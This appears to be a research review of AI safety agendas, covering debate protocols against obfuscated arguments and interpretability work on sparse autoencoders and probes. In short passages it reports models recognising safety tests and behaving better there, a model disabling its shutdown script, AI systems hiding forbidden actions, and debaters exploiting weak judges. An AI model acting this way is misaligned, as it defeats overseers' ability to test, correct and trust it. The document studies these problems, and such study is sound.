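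The judge can't simply distrust long arguments, because honest ones can be long too. Some of the honest physics arguments already had around 30 claims when less than half of the argument was written out, and an error in any of them could undermine the conclusion. If each of 30 claims independently has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 74%.

Irving and others had raised the theoretical problem several years earlier. The experiments showed that it wasn't limited to factoring, because people debating in ordinary language could often create it too. Barnes later said the experiments hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. So there is good evidence that the trick works, but weaker evidence of how often a determined opponent could expose it.

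A handful of researchers and some contractors reached this finding within about 18 months of the first human debates, before anyone had trained language models to debate. It made the original hope look too optimistic. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate might still verify arguments too long for a person to follow, but only if those arguments were small compared with the computing used in training. They turned to ways to trust, without an explicit argument, what a model has learned from data, and thought theory or machine-learning experiments would now be more useful than further human debates.

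Researchers could learn much more from this failure than from Redwood's. Barnes and Christiano had a method for producing the failure, so anyone with a new form of debate could check whether the same method defeated it.

### Making the dishonest side find the mistake

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids obfuscated arguments by requiring the debaters to write out their reasoning in full. If one side makes a mistake, the other can point to the step for a person to check. Under suitable assumptions, the honest side can always win with a realistic amount of computing, even if its opponent has unlimited computing. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is.

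The drawback is that somebody has to write out the whole argument in steps that people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the written argument can be far too long to produce even when the AI system's own reasoning is short. A method that handles such cases can examine only part of the argument, which brings back the original problem.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes who has to find the mistake. Alice splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then has to choose a subclaim and say whether Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low. If neither side can find a mistake, Bob wins.

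Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each of them a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, in which case Bob's estimate will be off by only ten percentage points. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, his error shrinks to about one point. Alice's reward depends on the size of Bob's error, so she gains very little from obfuscation.

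In this protocol, an honest Alice can win only if she can answer every subclaim that comes up. The proof also allows Bob's computation to grow with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each split. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so the splits have to be small.

The most restrictive assumption is stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong. Suppose the claim is that most published studies support a drug. If two-thirds of them do, a quarter of those supporting studies would have to be wrong to change the answer, so ρ is 4. If only 50 of 99 do, one mistake is enough, so ρ is 50. An argument that needs all of its subclaims to be true, such as the argument that an agenda will succeed when every part of it must work, has the worst possible ρ,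 equal to the number of subclaims.

If Alice can't find a stable argument for a true claim, she loses. This makes the method less useful but not less safe, because Bob can still defeat false claims on average. Barnes and Christiano suggested in 2020 that debate could check arguments that stay correct unless they contain many flaws, but they also believed that many important decisions couldn't be justified by any argument of this kind. The 2025 result makes their suggestion precise but doesn't resolve that concern.

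The original proof defined stability incorrectly, which led to an error in the main theorem. Three researchers found and fixed the error, and joined as coauthors on the corrected version of July 2026, about a year after the original. One reader of the original had admired the formal work but argued that it shouldn't much change people's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem.

Two of those three researchers later led the work behind a better protocol for the same class of problems. In the protocol from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Alice says which subclaims are true, and Bob either objects that her argument is too sensitive to small errors or chooses a subclaim to challenge. If Alice claims that two-thirds of the studies support the drug when most don't, at least a quarter of the studies she relies on don't support it. Bob then has at least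 a one-in-four chance of catching her if he challenges one of the studies she relies on at random.

If each subclaim needs a similar argument and the debate is five levels deep, Bob's chance of catching Alice falls to one in 1,024 (4^5), so he has to repeat the debate several thousand times to be fairly sure of catching her. This is still far less work than checking everything, because five levels with 99 subclaims per claim would contain 9.5 billion claims. Honesty is also the best strategy on each question, whatever the other side does, whereas the earlier guarantee held only on average and required Bob to adapt to Alice. Li and colleagues think this should make training more stable.

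They also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box, meaning that it can ask for judgements but assumes nothing about how people make them. The number of questions such a protocol needs grows with ρ^d for a debate d levels deep. To extend debate to less stable arguments, researchers will therefore have to assume something about how people judge.

An agenda might also do without the second debater. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, doubt that one can rely on having two equally able systems, one of which is truthful. They show that a single system can prove its answer to a much weaker judge if a small fraction of wrong judgements wouldn't change the answer, or if the judgements follow a simple enough algebraic formula. An agenda may therefore be able to replace debate, but the first condition is close to stability.

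### What else the debate plan needs

Solving obfuscated arguments would still leave much of the debate plan in doubt. When Buhl and colleagues wrote their safety case, they expected prover-estimator debate to deal with the problem, but they didn't think anyone could yet make a strong case of this kind. One gap is a lack of evidence about strategies avoided during training. To help fill it, they suggest training Bob further while keeping Alice fixed. If Alice's rewards don't fall much, that is some evidence that Alice hadn't been holding back.

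Several other assumptions are doubtful. Prover-estimator debate has no cross-examination, so a debater might again use a word in two senses. Some knowledge, such as a researcher's sense of which experiment is worth running, may come from experience, with no convincing step-by-step argument to support it. The authors weren't sure how to support the stability assumption and left the space for evidence blank.

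The safety case also covers only a setting in which a few mistakes can't do much harm. The system would work in a data centre with no outside connection, perhaps for 12 hours at a time, and the company would reset the data centre after each answer. Outside such a setting, a company would need to rule out rare but disastrous failures, the problem Redwood worked on.

Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgement to be one of the hardest things to secure. Random errors should average out during training, but a system could learn to exploit systematic ones. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested how well debate corrects mistaken beliefs. Their human experiments had 507 participants in total. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for and against claims about unfamiliar technologies, taking three turns each. Reading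 a debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41% to 58%, while hearing from a single AI adviser didn't help.

This is progress, but people choosing between two answers would get 50% by guessing, and the OpenAI team had wanted accuracy over 90%. The debates were also too short to test obfuscated arguments. When several people judged the same debate and the group weighted their votes, accuracy rose from 46% to 65%, so using more judges may be a cheap way to improve accuracy.

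With AI models as judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. These results matter because human judgement is expensive, so the safety case would use a model trained to imitate human judges for most decisions. That model might do better than these AI judges, which gave their own opinions, but someone would have to check that it benefits from debate as people do.

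Researchers have also begun to use debate in training. Carro and colleagues describe one study in which AI debaters became more accurate at mathematics but also learned to exploit a weaker AI judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), by contrast, reports that debate training led to less reward hacking than ordinary training by an AI judge. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. The study leaves for future work the tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically, where debate would be most useful.

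The human debates of 2019 and 2020 therefore redirected the agenda without ending it. Researchers now have protocols that defeat obfuscated arguments when the honest side has a stable argument, and proof that they can't do much better without learning more about human judgement. Without training any debaters, a team could next test how common stable arguments are. It could take research questions that experts have already settled and ask how many of the supporting claims would have to be wrong to change each answer. If most answers turned out to depend on a single claim, the team would know that these protocols can't support much of the safety case.

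## Interpretability: from superposition to practical use

Adversarial training and debate both rely on judging an AI system's outputs. Interpretability researchers try to learn what a system is doing from its internals, meaning its weights and activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input). ARC's heuristic explanations have a similar aim, but most interpretability researchers want explanations that people can understand. The most ambitious hope to reverse-engineer a network completely, much like recovering a program's source code from its compiled form.

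The ambitious version of interpretability can make a system safe only if researchers can do at least three things. They have to break a network's activations into units that each mean something. They have to make sure the units cover the whole network, so that nothing dangerous can happen in what is left over. And they have to be able to use the units to catch dangerous behaviour, such as deliberate deception. The agenda needs all three, because even a complete list of units wouldn't make the system safer if nobody could use it to catch such behaviour.

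### Why superposition came first

The neuron is the obvious unit to interpret. In InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, such as a curve, while others respond to several seemingly unrelated things. In language models, neurons with one clear meaning are rare.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied a possible reason why single neurons often respond to several unrelated features. A feature is, roughly, a property of the input that a network represents, such as a floppy ear. A network with more features than neurons can't give each feature its own neuron, but it can represent each one as a pattern of activity across several neurons. These patterns overlap, which is called superposition.

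"Toy Models of Superposition" describes tiny networks trained to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were usually present, a network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Overlapping features interfere, because when one is active the others look slightly active too. But rare features seldom occur together, so the interference causes little error. Larger networks can store many more features this way. In n dimensions, at most n directions can all be at right angles to each other, but the number that are nearly at right angles can grow exponentially with n.

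Elhage and colleagues cared about superposition because they wanted a way to show that a model would never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive someone. With a complete list of features, researchers could check every item and might find dangers nobody had thought to look for. The neurons of a network without superposition would provide that list.

A year later, Chris Olah, who co-wrote the paper, published *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023), which described a range of research that superposition was blocking. He saw a possible path to safety if researchers could solve both superposition and scalability, the problem of understanding networks with enormous numbers of features. He thought there was a significant chance this path wouldn't work. He also thought researchers in such a young field would learn more by following their curiosity than by working backwards from safety goals.

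Starting with superposition was reasonable because the other parts depended on it. Nobody could check that a list of features was complete, or use it to look for deception, without a way to find features.

The main tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network trained on the activations of the first. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) includes an early note on the approach, and that October Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used an SAE to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer language model. An SAE approximates each activation x as a sum of directions d₁, d₂ and so on, taken from a long list:

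x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ

Here b is a fixed offset, and each amount aᵢ is called a latent. Some SAEs have about 131,000 directions. Training makes the approximation as accurate as possible while penalising the SAE for using many latents at once, so only a few are active on any input. Researchers hope that each latent then corresponds to one feature. They don't have to specify the features in advance.

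### Detecting harmful requests

By 2024 many researchers were working on SAEs. They mostly judged an SAE by how accurately it could rebuild activations with few latents, which didn't show whether SAEs were useful for anything. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reported testing SAEs on a practical task, detecting harmful user requests to a chatbot.

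They compared SAEs with a linear probe, a very simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of a model's raw activations, with the weights fitted to labelled examples. The team expected the probe to do well on familiar kinds of prompt, but thought it might also rely on accidental patterns in the examples. A classifier that used only a few SAE latents should have been less prone to this, and so should have done better on unfamiliar prompts.

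The team trained the classifiers on 4,046 prompts, using activations from Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small language model. Some of the harmful prompts included jailbreaks, which are additions meant to trick a model into complying. Some of the harmless prompts looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. The team then tested the classifiers on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks and disguises that hadn't appeared in training.

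The score was the chance that a classifier would rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. No single latent could fit even the training examples. About 20 latents together fit them and also did well on new prompts of the same kind. They did distinctly worse on unfamiliar prompts, where the team had expected them to have an advantage. Training the SAEs further on chatbot conversations closed only about half the gap.

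SAEs did help the team clean its data. One latent separated harmful from harmless prompts by responding to question marks, which worked because only the harmless dataset contained questions. Fixing this probably helped the linear probe too, which made the comparison slightly unfair to SAEs.

Other researchers were getting similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested SAE classifiers on many datasets and found that they rarely beat simple methods. The team's informal account, *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, describes promising results that disappeared each time they looked hard for a strong baseline. Smith and colleagues deprioritized SAE research, but they kept SAEs as a tool and thought others should still work on them.

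### What the failure ruled out

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that the test didn't measure what it was supposed to. Even if an SAE split activations perfectly into concepts that people understand, Marks wrote, a classifier using a few of those concepts might not generalise better than a linear probe. The model's concept of harm might also differ from the one in the labels, in which case a perfect SAE would find the model's concept and perform worse than a probe fitted to the labels. Smith and colleagues partly agreed, and wrote that they were now much less sure that even the best possible SAE should outperform a probe.

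Neel Nanda, who leads the team, replied that the decision had rested on several failures, not just this one. Suppose a team had given SAEs a 30% chance of transforming interpretability. Suppose also SAEs had a 40% chance of matching the baseline on a task like this if they were going to transform the field, and 10% if they weren't. One failure lowers the 30% only to 22%, but three independent failures lower it to 11%. The real failures were probably not fully independent, since some tests relied on the same guess about what makes a classifier generalise.

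A less prominent result is a bigger problem for the ambitious agenda. Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations. These probes scored only about 0.002 lower than probes on the original activations on familiar prompts, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones (0.039 with the further-trained SAE). Marks's objection doesn't apply here, because these probes could use every latent. Some of the information about harmful intent was missing from the reconstructions. Researchers who want to rule out deception by checking every feature need an SAE that preserves this information, which matters most in unfamiliar situations.

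*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, presented at a 2026 conference, supports this with artificial data whose true features the researchers knew. Three of the four leading SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, though they reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. So an SAE can do fairly well on reconstruction, the usual measure, and still miss most of the features it was built to find.

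Whether this defeats the agenda depends on how many of its parts must succeed. Marks noted that many people had valued SAEs as a step towards "enumerative safety", the plan to check every feature, and thought those people should now be much less optimistic. He had never expected a complete and accurate account to be much more useful than a rough one. For anyone who shares his view, complete coverage is not a necessary part, and SAEs can be useful for generating hypotheses.

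### Starting from a task

In December 2025 the Google DeepMind team announced that it had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) recommend choosing a goal that matters for safety and then a "proxy task" that measures progress towards it on today's models. They advise researchers to try the simplest methods first and develop new ones only if those fail. Researchers exploring out of curiosity should set a time limit, ideally about two weeks, and then look for a task that would confirm their findings. If there isn't one, they can extend the limit once at most. Like the stopping rule X used for Foghorn, this one is fixed in advance, but it is much shorter.

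Nanda and colleagues' main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's safety tests had dropped to 0% because it had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction in its activations associated with being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. They had found the direction by comparing activations from a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did no better. Removing the direction could itself have caused some of the misaligned behaviour, which Nanda and colleagues consider unlikely but worth checking.

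Sometimes the simplest method is to read what the model wrote and adjust the prompt, without examining its internals. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that would have shut it down, the team suspected from its written reasoning that conflicting instructions had confused it. Once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

A commenter on the post objected that the most important discoveries rarely come with a plan for using them. Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Nanda and colleagues accept that some of the field should do open-ended work, but expect too many researchers to choose it because they enjoy it. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that once researchers have to beat simple baselines, work survives if it scores well, whether or not it produces understanding. This is a real risk, but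 a proxy task can test understanding directly. In one, a team trained a hidden goal into a model and other researchers had to find it.

### The case for full understanding

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which Leo Gao of OpenAI published four days later, gives two reasons to keep trying to understand networks fully. The first is that behaviour alone may not show whether a model is scheming. Gao compares studying behaviour to debugging a program by printing out a few values at a time, when a proper debugger would reveal mistaken assumptions all at once. The second is that future systems may be very different from today's, and researchers who know why a safety method works have a better chance of noticing when it is about to stop working.

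Gao also argues that progress in ambitious work can be measured. Researchers can check an explanation of a behaviour by disabling everything in the network that the explanation leaves out and seeing whether the behaviour persists. In 2022, an explanation of one simple behaviour involved more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

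But the comparison is imperfect because the team trained new models designed to be easier to understand. Elhage and colleagues had listed building models without superposition as one way around the problem, but expected them to perform much worse. Nanda and colleagues see no sign that such models will become cheap enough to compete with the best ordinary ones. Gao's more immediate goal is a fully understood model on the scale of GPT-1, from 2018, which might help researchers learn how to understand the next one. He acknowledges that full understanding "might not even be possible", and that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures.

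One commenter on Gao's post questioned whether the goal makes sense. They argued that a model contains more detail about the world than anyone could hold in their head, and that answering even one question with certainty would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the network invalidates the answer. If the goal is only to be more reliable than simple methods, the commenter saw little reason to call it ambitious. A supporter replied that simple methods have a limit, because training a model to look good to a detector may teach it to evade the detector. Understanding might be harder to evade and would help developers fix the cause of a problem. The supporter expected that the research might take ten years to produce results, perhaps with a lot of help from AI, so slow progress so far would be only weak evidence against it.

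### What changed in 2026

Anthropic's team, which had done most to promote the ambitious agenda, has since moved in the same direction as Google DeepMind's. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that the team used to focus mainly on understanding networks fully, but now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and people need to know why. Another is that reading a model's written reasoning is becoming less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps.

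The team's newer tools include alternatives to SAEs. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduces a method that turns activations directly into text, since an expert still has to interpret an SAE's output. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that the text may be invented and that nobody can trace which part of an activation produced it. Olah had raised a similar worry in 2023, that researchers using AI to audit AI would first have to trust the auditor. Work on SAEs also continues, and Anthropic's June 2026 *Circuits Updates* describes them as a valuable tool.

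Nick Cammarata of the startup Goodfire has questioned whether the original obstacle was what people thought. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review report, he went back to a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to both cars and cats. He argues that it detects a V shape they share, and that other apparently tangled neurons may have a logic that researchers have misread. Chris Potts of Stanford thinks this is little more than a hunch, and ARC's Jacob Hilton wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. One neuron is weak evidence about a language model. But The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's work while the company was discussing whether to acquire Goodfire or partner with it. The ambitious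 agenda may therefore gain a wealthy backer just as Anthropic turns to other work.

### Whether the practical test could have come earlier

Smith and colleagues could not have run their test in 2022 because it required an SAE for a model able to recognise harmful intent. In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues showed only that SAEs worked on a one-layer model, and researchers still had to find out whether they worked on larger ones. Nanda and colleagues say that over the next six months they solved problems like this but learned little about whether SAEs could make any activation understandable. A fair test was therefore probably possible from about spring 2024, so the avoidable delay was a little under a year.

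The team could have run the baseline sooner, because training a linear probe doesn't require an SAE. A probe score of 0.999 would have shown that no SAE could do better by more than 0.001, and the team could have looked for a harder task. A commenter on the 2025 results recalled that researchers had already found in 2023 that linear probes were great at classification, but the finding appeared only as one figure in a longer paper.

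Suppose a team in spring 2024 was planning to spend another 12 months improving SAEs, and a practical test would have taken two months. The test would have been worth running if it had more than a one-in-six chance of leading the team to drop that work. Testing early may have added less than two months, since the team eventually ran such a test anyway. The extra time would mainly have gone to repeating the test as SAEs improved.

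However, an early failure might not have persuaded anyone to stop. SAEs were new, and further training later closed half the gap, so researchers would have seen a bad score in 2024 as a reason to build better ones. Even in 2025, Smith and colleagues found it extremely hard to tell fundamental flaws from fixable ones. The test would have been more useful as a measure of progress. Nanda and colleagues now say they made significant tactical errors in 2024 by measuring how well SAEs rebuilt activations instead of how well they did on tasks.

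That criticism doesn't depend entirely on hindsight. Elhage and colleagues had pointed out in 2022 that nobody knew the true features of a real model, which was a reason to doubt any score not based on a practical task or artificial data. But nobody could have been confident that SAEs would lose. The team was surprised by how badly the SAEs did and how well the probes did. Some of the best tasks also didn't exist yet, because before 2025 models rarely showed signs of recognising tests.

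The early researchers were also partly wrong about what would be difficult. Elhage and colleagues expected that applying something like an SAE to a large language model would be a major engineering challenge, but the method still worked when researchers tried it. The bigger problems were that the set of features was incomplete and that simpler methods could do many of the same tasks. Olah had named superposition and scalability as the two problems to solve, and called the remaining step, from a full list of features to a guarantee about behaviour, vague and highly speculative. Researchers understood that step least, and they had no practical test of it until they had spent more than a year improving SAEs.
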